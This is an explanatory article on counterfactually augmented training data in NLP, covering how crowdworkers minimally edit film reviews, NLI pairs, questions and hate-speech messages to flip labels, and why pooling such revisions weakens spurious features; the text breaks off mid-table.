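# Counterfactually revised examples as training data: what label-flipping edits teach a model

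## What a revised example tells a learner that a label does not

A revised example is a copy of a labelled example with the smallest edit that makes a different label correct. Researchers in natural language processing add such copies to classifiers' training data, hoping that the classifiers will rely less on accidental cues. The original is called the seed example, and seeds and revisions together form counterfactually augmented data (CAD). The data is "counterfactual" because each revision shows how the text might have read had its label been different. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) proposed the method in *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* and paid online workers to rewrite film reviews and pairs of sentences.

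In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) rewrote a negative IMDb film review as a positive one. They made the pair to test models rather than train them, but the edit is the same kind used to make counterfactually revised training examples. In the original, the reviewer admires the ambition of a filmmaker named Park but regrets the result.

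| Original (negative) | Revision (positive) |
|---|---|
| Park's efforts "add up to so very little" | Park's efforts "come to fruition" |
| the premise is "promising" | the premise is "perfect" |
| the gags are "copious" | the gags are "hilarious" |
| the film "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" with its audience | the film "creates a deep connection" |

The editors also dropped an expression of surprise and changed a "but" to an "and". They left unchanged the tribute to Park's ambition and vision, the word "effort" and the remark that "offbeat humour abounds".

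### Why labels alone leave the reasons open

In supervised classification, a program receives inputs with their correct labels and adjusts numerical weights until its predictions match the labels. A common case is sentiment analysis, the task of deciding whether a text expresses a favourable or an unfavourable opinion. One of the simplest models for it ignores word order. It gives each word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a review, and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. A word gets a negative weight if that reduces the errors on the training reviews, regardless of why the word occurs with negative labels.

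Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear model of this kind on about 1,700 film reviews. "Horror" was among the strongest signs of a negative review and "romantic" among the strongest signs of a positive one. "Script", "minutes" and "effort" also counted towards a negative label. A reader knows that "horror" names a genre and "awful" expresses a judgement, but in the training data both are words that appear more often in negative reviews. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007), in *Using "Annotator Rationales" to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization*, called this a credit assignment problem, in which many features of a document could account for its label and the algorithm needs a lot of data to identify the ones that did.

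Even unlimited data from the same source may not settle the matter. Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, show this with a small mathematical model. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and it comes with two groups of features, here reduced to one feature each:

- xᵣ given y follows a normal distribution with mean yμᵣ and variance σᵣ²
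- xₛ given y follows a normal distribution with mean yμₛ and variance σₛ²

The two lines have the same form. They differ only in that μₛ and σₛ may change on new data, and the training set does not show this. If both μ's and both variances equal 1, least-squares regression gives each feature a weight of 1/3, with a mean squared error of 1/3. A model that used xᵣ alone would have an error of 1/2 on the same data, so training favors the model that uses both features.

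Here xᵣ is a robust feature, one whose relation to the label stays the same when the source of the data changes. xₛ is a spurious feature, which predicts the label in one dataset but isn't part of what makes the label correct. The difference shows up in an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, which uses data from a different source than the training data. For instance, someone might train a classifier on film reviews and test it on reviews of household goods. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020) point out in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* that most consumer products belong to no film genre, while "excellent" and "awful" mean the same as before. But a spurious feature doesn't have to fail on every new source. Kaushik and colleagues add that a link between genre and sentiment in book reviews could well hold for audiobooks.

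Much of the research on revised examples concerns a second task, natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether a premise entails, contradicts or leaves open a hypothesis. If the premise puts students inside a lecture hall and the hypothesis is that they are indoors, the label is "entailment". One of the workers in the study by Kaushik and colleagues put the students on a soccer field instead, which makes the label "contradiction". The robust feature in this pair is the relation between the two places. NLI data also contains many spurious features. Gardner and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur in entailment examples in SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs by online workers. Regularities like this, which come from how people wrote or chose the examples, are called annotation artifacts. They can help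 a model classify many pairs correctly. A neural network that saw only the hypotheses classified 69 percent of the SNLI test pairs correctly, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34.7 percent.

### The causal meaning of "spurious"

Ordinary statistical learning has no concept that separates "horror" from "awful", since both help predict the label. Kaushik and colleagues borrow one from the study of causation. They call an association spurious if it arises from confounding, such as a common cause, and no direct or indirect causal path connects the two things. The test is to change the feature and check whether the label still applies. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of the tide, which correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the phase of the moon. Altering the tide would not make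 the night brighter. With film reviews, the common cause might be how studios make films of a given genre. If many horror films in a collection were poorly produced, their reviewers would write "horror" and also complain, but replacing "horror" with "western" in one of those reviews would not make it positive.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (Feder, Keith and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example from medicine. A research centre trains a classifier to find a diagnosis in patient records from several hospitals. The hospitals differ in how often they see the condition and in how their staff write, so formatting markers predict the diagnosis. At a hospital outside the training set, the markers are useless and accuracy falls.

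*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses restaurant sentences to show that a word's correlation with the label is a poor guide to whether changing the word would change the label. Suppose that praise for pizza and complaints about sushi each make up (1+α)/4 of the data, while complaints about pizza and praise for sushi each make up (1−α)/4. With α = 0.6, 80 percent of the pizza sentences are positive, yet replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in any sentence doesn't change its label. If diners elsewhere prefer sushi, α is negative there, and a learned rule that pizza indicates praise is wrong. Now suppose that satisfied customers write "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often, and dissatisfied customers do the same with "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious". Then "delicious" has no correlation with the label, although replacing it with "disappointing" flips the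 label of every sentence containing it. Eisenstein concludes that identifying spurious features requires knowledge of the task, some of which a person supplies by editing a review.

A feature that fails on new data is not always spurious under the causal definition. Feder and colleagues note that "boring" may count more heavily against a book than against a kitchen appliance. They do not call the word spurious, because it bears on the opinion even though its weight changes with the source. Usage of the term also varies. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, counts both coincidental and confounded associations as spurious.

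### A label, a rationale, a reason and a revision

An annotator who reads the Park review could record more than the label "negative". They could also mark a span of the text as the reason for the label, called a rationale, or explain the label in their own words. The table shows both alongside the revision. Its rationale and explanation are illustrations, not collected from annotators.

| Annotation | For the Park review | What a learner can take from it | What remains unknown |
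|---|---|---|---|
| Label | "negative" | The text as a whole goes with this label | Which words matter |
| Rationale | marks on "so very little" and "fails miserably" | These words support the label | The role of the unmarked words, and what would support the other label |
| Written reason | "There are plenty of jokes, but the film leaves its audience cold." | An argument, possibly with facts from outside the text | Which words in the text carry the argument |
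| Revision | the edits listed above | These edits together change the label, and the remaining words are compatible with both labels | Which of the edits did the work, and which others would have done it |

Zaidan and colleagues asked annotators to highlight the words in a review that would tell someone to see a film or avoid it. The guidelines said that nobody needed to mark everything, and one annotator averaged 5 phrases per review while another averaged 11, so an unmarked phrase may still matter. The researchers then deleted highlighted phrases and trained the classifier to be less confident about the shortened review than about the whole one. At the largest training size, accuracy rose from 88.5 to 92.2 percent, a substantial gain from such coarse hints. But deleting the harshest phrase from a bad review only makes it a weaker bad review, and doesn't show the classifier what praise would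 look like in the same place.

Incomplete marking is a general problem. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021), a survey of such datasets, distinguishes sufficient highlights, which support the label on their own, from comprehensive ones, which include all of the evidence. It cites a reviewer who calls a film "extraordinarily horrendous" and refuses to waste any more words on it. Marking "extraordinarily horrendous" is sufficient, but a comprehensive highlight would include the refusal, which also shows the opinion. Typical instructions ask annotators for sufficient highlights but not comprehensive ones.

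Written reasons can include knowledge that appears nowhere in the input. In one of the survey's examples, a racing dog runs on a track in the NLI premise and around his yard in the hypothesis. The annotator labelled the pair a contradiction and explained that race tracks are not usually in people's yards. Highlighting words in the pair could not have supplied that fact. However, a classifier has no direct way to turn such an explanation into weights on those words.

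A revision avoids this problem because it is itself a labelled text, and any classifier can train on it without modification. Kaushik and colleagues concede that rationales are easier to collect but find it less clear how to train deep neural networks on them, since the features inside such networks do not separate neatly. A revision also gives evidence about the words the editor left alone. "Effort", which the linear model had weighted as negative, appears in both versions of the Park review, once under each label. Reviews of horror films likewise keep the word "horror" when workers turn complaints into praise.

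A revision records only one of several edits that would flip the label, so the words the editor left alone may still matter. Two people who flip the same review will mostly change different words. Kaushik and colleagues gave each review to two workers and found that, on average, both had changed 25.5 percent of the edited positions. The share was 41.6 percent for reviews of up to 50 words and punctuation marks, and 16.2 percent for the longest reviews. In the Park pair, the editor left "offbeat humour abounds" unchanged, though it is plainly praise. Joshi and He give a clearer example from NLI, with a premise about a woman whose two children are eating pizza. Changing "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis produces a contradiction, but so does changing "two" to "three". If the editor changes only "eating", "two" appears under both labels, just as an irrelevant word would, and a model trained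 on many such pairs can learn to ignore it.

In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) define two probabilities that help describe what a single flip establishes. The probability of necessity is the chance that an example's label would change if a feature took some other value. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question. For sentiment, both are close to zero for a film title such as "Titanic". For contradiction, "not" often has high necessity but low sufficiency, because many sentences contain it without contradicting anything. A revision gives one observation of each kind by showing that, in this context, changing the old words removed the old label and the new words produced the new one. When an editor changes several phrases at once, the observation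 applies only to the whole set. Revisions are also biased towards finding necessity, because the probability of necessity averages over all replacements that fit the context, while an editor picks one that changes the label.

### Edits that flip the label and edits that keep it

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton use "counterfactually augmented data" to mean data that contains only edits that change the label. The term "counterfactual data augmentation" is broader. *CoCoGEC* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, uses it for controlled changes that either preserve labels or systematically modify them. Eisenstein's sentence "the pizza was amazing" allows both kinds of change. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" keeps the opinion favourable, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not.

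Paraphrases and synonym substitutions are label-preserving edits. So are swaps of gendered words, such as changing "he" to "she" in "the doctor ran because he is late", which researchers have used to weaken stereotypes in language models' training data. Label-flipping edits have also been used on text other than film reviews. *SALAD* (2025), for example, describes a training method in which a language model rewrites sexist sentences as non-sexist ones and vice versa.

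Feder and colleagues connect the two kinds of edit to two kinds of test. An invariance test changes something that should not matter, such as the hospital's writing style, and checks that the prediction stays the same. A sensitivity test makes the smallest change that flips the true label and checks that the prediction flips too. A model fails the first test if its prediction about a film changes when "horror" becomes "western", and label-preserving pairs correct this directly. If it still predicts "negative" for the rewritten Park review, it fails the second test and needs label-flipping pairs. The second failure can be severe. The linear model that Kaushik and colleagues trained on original reviews classified 80 percent of other original reviews correctly but only 51 percent of revised ones, about the same as guessing. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to fool a model, test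 for the first failure. Gardner and colleagues call them almost the methodological opposite of their own edits, since the model's decision changes while the correct label does not.

Neither kind of edit can replace the other. Sentences with "he" and "she" exchanged contain no evidence that "awful" matters, however many there are. Label-flipping pairs provide evidence about both failures, since the retained words appear under both labels, but for those words the evidence is indirect and, as with "two" children, sometimes misleading. Label-preserving pairs are risky when applied to the wrong feature. Researchers often list negation among the spurious features of NLI datasets, but Joshi and colleagues object to treating it like a film title. A model should not predict "contradiction" every time "not" appears, but a model that has learned to ignore the word cannot tell "will grow" from "will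 not grow".

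## How people are asked to revise examples

Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton recruited their editors on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They accepted only U.S. residents who had completed at least 500 jobs and had an approval rate above 97 percent. They used pilot runs to help set the pay and rewrote the instructions in response to workers' comments. In all, 713 people took part, and the final datasets contain edits by 518 of them.

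### Revising a film review

The seeds came from IMDb, a dataset of 50,000 film reviews. To keep the job manageable, the researchers left out the longest fifth and drew 2,500 of the remaining reviews at random, half of them positive and half negative. The instructions asked workers for a small number of changes, under three conditions:

- The new label accurately describes the revised review.
- The review remains coherent.
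- No part of the review changes unnecessarily.

Because the revised text had to be coherent, workers couldn't just change "awful" to "wonderful" in a review that goes on to complain about the ticket price. The ban on unnecessary changes makes a comparison with the seed informative, since a worker could otherwise write a new positive review from scratch. These two requirements can conflict. A long review with many complaints needs many changes to stay coherent, and workers had to judge for themselves when further changes became unnecessary.

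Two workers revised each review. Over four weeks, the researchers read every revision and rejected about 2 percent because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. They do not mention rejecting any revision for changing too much, so they seem to have left it to the workers to avoid unnecessary edits. They approved no revision for 60 reviews. For each of the other 2,440, they picked one approved revision at random. This left 1,707 pairs of original and revised reviews for training, 245 for tuning the models and 488 for testing.

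### Revising a premise or a hypothesis

A natural language inference (NLI) example has two texts and one of three labels, so it can be revised in several ways. Kaushik and colleagues drew 2,500 sentence pairs from SNLI and set up two tasks. In one, a worker kept the premise and rewrote the hypothesis twice, once for each of the other two labels. In the other, a worker kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise twice. Instead of using the labels' technical names, the instructions described the second sentence as definitely true, definitely false or possibly true, given the first.

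For example, one premise describes an older man with glasses who raises his eyebrows in surprise. The original hypothesis, that the man has no glasses, contradicts it. "The man wears glasses" follows from the premise, and "The man wears bifocals" may or may not be true.

If workers had revised only hypotheses, a model could still have predicted labels without using the premises. Each new hypothesis has a single label, and its wording alone may be enough to predict that label. When a worker revises the premise, the same hypothesis appears under all three labels, so its wording alone no longer predicts the label.

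The researchers demonstrated the difference with the hypothesis-only network mentioned earlier, which had scored 69 percent on the original test pairs. It still scored 53.2 percent on pairs with revised hypotheses, compared with 34.6 percent for always choosing the most common label, but only 15.4 percent on pairs with revised premises. The last score is far below chance because each hypothesis appears twice in that test, with the two labels it did not originally have. When the network predicts the original label, it gets both pairs wrong. In the other 31 percent of cases, it predicts one of the new labels and gets one of the two pairs right, for an overall score of about 15.5 percent.

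Training on revised premises alone is not enough either. When the researchers trained BERT, a neural network that had already learned from a large body of text, only on pairs with revised premises, it correctly classified 66.3 percent of the test pairs with revised premises but only 50.1 percent of those with revised hypotheses. Training only on revised hypotheses gave 67.0 percent on revised hypotheses and 47.4 percent on revised premises. Training on both kinds gave 64.6 percent on revised premises and 67.8 percent on revised hypotheses, although with twice as many training pairs.

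A separate group of workers checked the labels. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers examined the pair themselves if the verdict was not unanimous. They kept a seed only if all four of its revisions were valid, and discarded about 9 percent of the data. If errors were independent, a failure rate of slightly more than 2 percent per revision would be enough to lose that many seeds, so NLI workers did not necessarily make more than four times as many mistakes as the people who revised film reviews. The final training set has 6,664 revised pairs, half with new premises and half with new hypotheses. Another 800 revised pairs are for tuning and 1,600 for testing.

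### The kinds of edit people made

Kaushik and colleagues found eight common kinds of edit in the film reviews.

| Kind of edit | Original | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing a modifier | "highly fascinating" | "highly expected" |
| Inserting a modifier | "landscape and setting" | "predictable landscape and setting" |
| Adding a qualifier | "more and more intriguing" | "only slightly more intriguing" |
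| Presenting a fact as a hope | a world that "is fantastic" | a world that "is supposed to be fantastic" |
| Suggesting sarcasm | a "deep and realistic view" | the same adjectives in scare quotes, followed by "(who are they kidding?)" |
| Inserting a phrase | "hardly any action" | "hardly any action (or reason to continue watching past 10 minutes)" |
| Changing the perspective | "not all of the story makes full sense" | "some of the story makes sense" |
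| Changing the rating | one of the "worst" scenes, 3 stars out of 10 | one of the "wildest" scenes, 8 stars out of 10 |

Only some of these edits replace a positive word with a negative one. The sarcastic version keeps "deep" and "realistic" in a review that is now negative. For a model that only adds up word weights, this is evidence that the two adjectives are weak predictors of sentiment, although a reader would recognise them as ironic praise.

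In NLI, the edits mostly concern facts. The examples below include changes to both hypotheses and premises.

| Kind of edit | Unchanged sentence | Edited sentence | Change of label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a negation | Premise: an older man has glasses | Hypothesis: he "has no glasses" becomes he "wears glasses" | Contradiction to entailment |
| Changing a number | Premise: a lady is with a baby and four other children | Hypothesis: "three children" becomes "many children" | Contradiction to entailment |
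| Inserting a relationship | Premise: a woman speaks to another woman | Hypothesis: "another woman" becomes "a family member" | Entailment to neutral |
| Using a more general word | Hypothesis: an elderly woman is in a crowd | Premise: "elderly woman" becomes "elderly person" | Entailment to neutral |
| Adding indirect evidence | Hypothesis: a man is fishing | Premise: the man on the river bank now has "only a camera" | Neutral to contradiction |

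An edit can also expose an assumption behind the original label. One SNLI premise described a young man laughing in front of a grill, and its label for the hypothesis "A man is outside" was entailment. A worker changed the label to neutral by replacing the grill with a chair. The original label had depended on the unstated belief that people use grills outdoors.

In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) automatically counted the kinds of edit made in these film reviews and in two other datasets, on sexism and hate speech. They compared each revision with its seed and checked whether the added or deleted words appeared in any of five word lists. One revision could count towards several lists.

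| Word list | Film reviews | Sexism | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative words | 98% | 18% | 55% |
| Gender words | 11% | 79% | 21% |
| Hateful terms for identities | 3% | 15% | 23% |
| Negation | 75% | 10% | 16% |
| Hedges, such as "perhaps" | 39% | 1% | 13% |

Sen and colleagues call an edit construct-driven if it acts directly on what the label measures, as when an editor removes a gender word from a sexist message. General devices such as negation and sarcasm are construct-agnostic. The table shows that people mostly edit sentiment through evaluative words and sexism through references to gender. It is less informative about how often each device caused the label to flip. Film reviews are long and an editor may change many phrases, so a "not" among the changes counts as negation even if it contributed little. The identity list also consists of hateful terms and slurs,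 so it may miss neutral names for groups, such as "immigrants", which an editor replaced with "my brother" in one hate-speech example.

### How far two editors agree

Because two workers revised each film review, Kaushik and colleagues could compare where they had made changes. For each editor, they marked the positions of all replacements and insertions, and then computed the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of positions, A and B:

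J = (number of positions in both A and B) / (number of positions in A or B or both)

The figures given earlier use this measure, with an average of 25.5 percent, 41.6 percent for the shortest reviews and 16.2 percent for the longest. The percentage falls steadily as reviews get longer, and is 26.3 percent for reviews of 101 to 150 tokens (words and punctuation marks). The average was 19.3 percent for replacements alone and 14.3 percent for insertions alone.

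These similarities are lower than the share of each editor's changes that match the other's. If two editors each change ten places and have four in common, they have changed sixteen places between them, so J is 25 percent even though 40 percent of each one's changes match. For editors who make equally many changes, a similarity of 25.5 percent means that about 41 percent of each one's changes match the other's. That share is about 59 percent for the shortest reviews and 28 percent for the longest. But J measures only where editors made changes, so two people who replaced the same word count as agreeing there even if one wrote "flawless" and the other "passable".

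The disagreement has at least two possible causes. A long review usually contains several judgements, and an editor can reverse one of them, tone it down, or leave it in place and mock it, so two careful people could produce different revisions without either making a needless change. Some workers may also have changed more than necessary, which the inspection of the reviews was not designed to catch. The similarity scores cannot distinguish between these explanations.

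An edit is unlikely to show the only reason for a label. The published data includes only one revision per review, so it doesn't show how much editors vary. If both editors made the same number of changes, on average about three in five of the other editor's changes were in places that the published revision leaves alone, though some of those changes may have been unnecessary.

How much low agreement between editors matters depends on what they are supposed to be doing. In their later paper on why the method works, Kaushik and colleagues offer two interpretations of the task. In the first, the text determines the label, and the editor changes the features that make the label apply. Low agreement is awkward for this interpretation, since two editors of the same review should be looking for the same features. In the second, the reviewer's opinion determines the text, and the editor imagines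 what the same person would have written with the opposite opinion. Different editors will naturally imagine different reviews, each plausible. The second interpretation fits the disagreement better, but it gives less support for treating the edited words as a complete explanation of the label. The researchers call their analysis speculative.

### Several edits of one question

Khashabi, Khot and Sabharwal (2020), in *More Bang for Your Buck*, collected several edits for each seed question. The seeds came from BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions, each paired with a passage that answers it. Workers saw the question, answer and passage, and changed the question so that the answer flipped. They could add or remove up to four terms, and the result had to be proper English. One seed question was whether the television series *Da Vinci's Demons* would have a fourth season, and the answer was "no".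 One worker changed the question to whether there had been a third season. Another edit changed it to whether there would be "no season 4".

To encourage workers to write harder questions, the researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, on the original BoolQ questions. They asked workers to keep editing until the model had low confidence in the correct answer. Workers did not have to make the model answer wrongly, and some of the final questions are easy for it.

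The questions then went through two rounds of checking:

1. Three workers answered each question with "yes", "no" or "cannot be inferred from the paragraph". They saw all the versions of a question together, which saved time. The researchers removed questions without a consistent majority answer and those that most workers considered unanswerable.
2. Workers answered each remaining question separately, with only "yes" and "no" to choose from. This was to make sure that a question made sense without its neighbours. The researchers again removed questions on which people disagreed.

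The dataset has 17,323 questions in 4,064 clusters, each a seed with its edits. The median cluster has three questions and the average is 4.3, so some seeds have many more edits than others. Not every edit flips the answer. The researchers wanted a substantial proportion to do so, but the checkers decided the final answers, and a question could stay in the dataset with the same answer as its seed. Such questions are label-preserving edits rather than revised examples in the strict sense.

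People answered 89.4 percent of the new questions correctly, about the same as the 89.0 percent reported for the original dataset, so the edits had evidently not made the questions harder for people. The accuracy of RoBERTa trained on BoolQ fell from 86.1 to 68.7 percent, partly because workers had been looking for questions that a model of the same kind found difficult.

Khashabi and colleagues screened workers more strictly than Kaushik and colleagues had. They admitted only workers with Mechanical Turk's "Master" status in four English-speaking countries, and required them to pass a test on the instructions. Pilot runs had shown that people use different strategies for "yes" and "no" questions, so the researchers collected the two kinds in separate phases.

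*CORE* (2022), a study of automatically retrieved suggestions for edits, provides some evidence that a good approval record is not enough. Workers needed 1,000 approved jobs and a 90 percent approval rate but took no qualification test. Their revisions of NLI hypotheses, made with suggestions on screen, were poor, and the researchers recruited computer science graduate students instead. The study was small and used a lower approval threshold, so it does not show how much a test alone would have helped.

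### Editing hateful and sexist messages

The usual rules for manual editing now include more than minimal change. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) also lists fluency, diversity and requirements specific to the task, such as that a revised question must be answerable from its passage. Realism and variety were especially important to Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, who built a dataset for detecting hate speech. Their annotators first wrote messages meant to fool a classifier and then edited messages to flip the label, from hateful to not hateful or the reverse. For the edits, they received no feedback from the classifier. The guidelines told them to:

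- keep the message realistic;
- make sure that it clearly meets the definition of the new label;
- vary the types of hate, the targets and the ways of editing;
- make as few changes as possible while doing all of this.

Minimal change therefore comes second to the other aims. Annotators often replaced the target, changing "black people" to "the local council", for example, or turned an insult into praise. They also negated attacks, as in "Muslims are not a threat to the UK", or placed a hateful statement inside a quotation or comment. A later study, *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023), measured an average distance of 6.68 tokens between these revisions and their seeds.

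Twenty annotators did the work over four months. They attended an introduction, a half-day training session and daily meetings, and each had at least one individual session. A second annotator checked each edit, and an expert reviewed any that the checker marked as wrong or unrealistic. The dataset has about 15,000 edits, and the researchers later found 18 that had not flipped the label. That count includes only edits recorded with the same label as their seeds, so it would leave out any edit wrongly recorded as flipping the label.

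A single checker also offers limited protection when people disagree about what counts as hateful. Vidgen and colleagues measured agreement on the messages annotators wrote from scratch, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha was 0.815 in the first round that included edits, but 0.55 and 0.52 in the next two, when annotators took inspiration from real hateful content and wrote subtler messages. The researchers did not report alpha for the edits.

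The researchers did correct other problems between rounds. Some annotators had reused sentence templates and changed only the name of the group, partly to cover many groups and partly to exploit a weakness they had found in the classifier. The researchers banned templates because a model could learn them too easily. They also found that models were substantially less accurate on messages by annotators whose work was not in the training data, which suggests that the models had learned individual annotators' writing habits.

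Samory, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Call me sexist, but*, collected edits in one direction only, from sexist to not sexist. The original messages were tweets and statements from psychological questionnaires that measure sexist attitudes. Workers had to make each message non-sexist with minimal changes and keep it coherent. One message said that women should not be allowed to drive trucks with trailers, and a worker replaced "women" with "people without proper license". For the claim that women are usually not as smart as men, the instructions suggested changing "smart" to "tall", which removes the sexism but keeps the reference to women.

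To take part, workers needed more than 10,000 approved jobs and an approval rate above 99 percent, and had to classify four out of five test sentences correctly. They produced 2,247 revisions of 1,303 sexist messages, often several for the same message. Other workers then judged the revisions, and the researchers discarded any that still seemed sexist. The edits were short, with an average distance of 2.42 tokens in the sample that Sen and colleagues measured.

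If editors only remove sexism from messages, the dataset contains no examples of edits that introduce it. Every revision is also labeled "not sexist", so any phrase that editors tend to use becomes a clue to that label. Editing in both directions reduces this risk. Samory and colleagues tried to limit it by letting revisions make up only half of the non-sexist training examples. The rest are non-sexist messages without an editor's phrasing, but the sexist half of the data still contains no edited messages.

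## Why training on revised pairs should change what a model learns

The simplest argument for training on revised examples comes from counting words. Suppose that 100 reviews in a training set contain "horror" and 70 of them are negative. A classifier that relies on word counts will treat "horror" as a sign of a negative review. Editors then revise all 100 reviews to flip their labels but leave the word in place. The revisions add 70 positive reviews and 30 negative ones, so "horror" now appears in 100 reviews of each kind and no longer predicts the label.

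"Awful" keeps most of its association with the label because editors change it when they flip the label. Suppose it appears in 40 negative reviews and in 5 positive ones that mention awful weather. When editors make the negative reviews positive, they delete the word from 35 of the 40. When they make the positive reviews negative, they keep the 5 mentions of awful weather and add "awful" to 20 other reviews. The table gives the totals for these invented figures and the weights from naive Bayes, a classifier that scores a word by the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in positive texts to its frequency in negative ones.

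| Word | Originals (negative / positive) | Revisions (negative / positive) | Pooled (negative / positive) | Weight from originals | Weight from pooled data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "horror" | 70 / 30 | 30 / 70 | 100 / 100 | −0.85 | 0 |
| "awful" | 40 / 5 | 25 / 5 | 65 / 10 | −2.08 | −1.87 |

Revised reviews alone are as misleading about "horror" as the originals, but in the opposite direction. Kaushik and colleagues found that "horror", "romantic" and similar words also had high weights in linear models trained only on revisions, but stopped being predictive in the combined data. One linear classifier trained only on revised reviews correctly classified 91.2 percent of other revised reviews but only 58.3 percent of originals. After training on both sets, it correctly classified 87.3 percent of revised reviews and 83.7 percent of originals.

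The researchers also measured how well the unedited text predicts the label. They trained classifiers on the original reviews with the edited passages deleted, then tested them on complete reviews. The remaining text was compatible with either label, yet three of the five classifiers still scored between 57.8 and 60.2 percent, where guessing would give 50. BERT scored 49.2 percent. Some of this signal may come from opinions the editors left unchanged, but much of it is presumably the kind of association that pooling cancels.

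The cancellation is complete only if every original has a revision. When Kaushik and colleagues added the 1,700 revised reviews to 19,000 originals, naive Bayes classified just 48.4 percent of the revised test reviews correctly, compared with 91.2 percent after training on equal numbers of both. With eleven originals to each revision, the revisions barely change the counts.

In NLI, the same argument applies to whole hypotheses, since each one appears under all three labels when workers revise its premise. A network given only the hypotheses scored 60.2 percent on the original test pairs after training on 8,300 original pairs. It scored 44.0 percent after training on a mixture of the same size in which four out of five pairs were revisions. After training on revisions alone, it scored 32.4 percent, slightly worse than always choosing the most common label.

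Counting doesn't fully explain what neural networks learn, because they can combine features. A network could learn that "horror" indicates a negative review in text that reads like an original and a positive one in text that reads like a revision. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell original film reviews from revised ones 77.3 percent of the time, so this shortcut is available for film reviews. For NLI pairs, BERT did little or no better than always answering "revised".

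### A confounder and a noisy measurement

Word counts explain how an association disappears, but not why a model would rely on "horror" when the same review also says "awful". In their later paper, Kaushik and colleagues study this with a linear model of four variables:

- z = u_z
- x₁ = bz + u₁
- x₂ = cz + u₂
- y = ax₁ + u_y

The u's are independent, normally distributed noise terms, and a, b and c are fixed numbers. Only x₁ affects y. In a film review, x₁ could stand for the evaluative words, x₂ for the genre words and y for the verdict, treated as a number. The hidden variable z is a confounder, such as the way studios make films of a given genre.

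Least-squares regression predicts y as β₁x₁ + β₂x₂. Its weights depend on the variances and covariances of the variables:

β₁ = [Var(x₂)·Cov(x₁,y) − Cov(x₁,x₂)·Cov(x₂,y)] / D

β₂ = [Var(x₁)·Cov(x₂,y) − Cov(x₁,x₂)·Cov(x₁,y)] / D

where D = Var(x₁)·Var(x₂) − Cov(x₁,x₂)².

If a, b, c and all the noise variances equal 1, then x₁ and x₂ each have variance 2, Cov(x₁,x₂) = 1, Cov(x₁,y) = 2 and Cov(x₂,y) = 1. The regression weights are β₁ = (4 − 1)/3 = 1 and β₂ = (2 − 2)/3 = 0. The weight on x₂ is zero even though x₂ correlates with y, because x₂ adds no information about y once x₁ is known.

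This changes if the regression uses only a noisy version of x₁. Noise of variance 1 raises the variance of the measured feature from 2 to 3 and leaves the covariances unchanged. Now β₁ = (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6 and β₂ = (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2. The genre words are now useful because they carry information about z, which helps to reconstruct the part of x₁ obscured by the noise. With more noise, the weight on x₁ falls towards 0 and the weight on x₂ rises towards 0.5, its value in a regression on x₂ alone.

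Kaushik and colleagues concede that the words of a review are not noisy measurements, but argue that a network trained on a limited sample represents the text imperfectly, which has an effect similar to measurement noise. On this account, a classifier uses "horror" because it has not fully learned to read the sentences that express the opinion.

Suppose someone intervenes on x₁, setting it without regard to z. Cov(x₁,x₂) and Cov(x₂,y) both become 0, so the weight on x₂ returns to 0 even though x₁ is measured with as much noise as before. If x₁ keeps a variance of 2, its weight becomes 2/3 rather than 1, because the noise still makes x₁ less reliable.

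Revising a review resembles such an intervention. The editor supplies a second value of x₁ that fits the opposite label, rather than choosing one at random, so each x₂ occurs with both labels. In the linear model, an editor might replace x₁ with −x₁ and leave x₂ alone. The covariance of x₁ and x₂ is then 1 in the seed examples, −1 in the revised examples, and 0 in the pooled data. The covariance of x₂ and y cancels in the same way. This extends the "horror" argument to a model that weighs several features together.

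In the worked example, the change also reduces accuracy on data from the original source. The regression with weights 0.6 and 0.2 has a mean squared error of 1.60 on that data, while the one with weights 2/3 and 0 has an error of 1.67. If a new source reverses the link between z and x₂, so that c = −1, the error of the first regression rises to 1.92 and the error of the second stays at 1.67. The first remains more accurate as long as c is above about 0.37. Ignoring the spurious feature therefore improves accuracy only when its link to the label weakens considerably.

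### The editor as a simulator

Kaushik and colleagues also work out an anticausal version of the model, in which the reviewer's opinion y determines the text. A second hidden attribute q, such as the film's genre, influences other words:

- y = bz + u_y and q = az + u_q
- x₁ = dy + u₁ and x₂ = cq + u₂

If there is no measurement noise and every coefficient and variance equals 1, the weights are 5/8 on x₁ and 1/8 on x₂. The genre words always add a little information because evaluative words are an imperfect sign of the opinion.

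The intervention here is on y. The dataset's designer assigns the opposite opinion, and the editor simulates the result by writing the review that the same person would have written about the same film if they had held that opinion and everything else had stayed the same. Once y no longer depends on z, x₂ carries no information about y, so its weight in the regression is 0.

| Situation | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ |
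|---|---|---|
| Text determines label, exact measurement | 1 | 0 |
| The same, with noise of variance 1 on x₁ | 0.60 | 0.20 |
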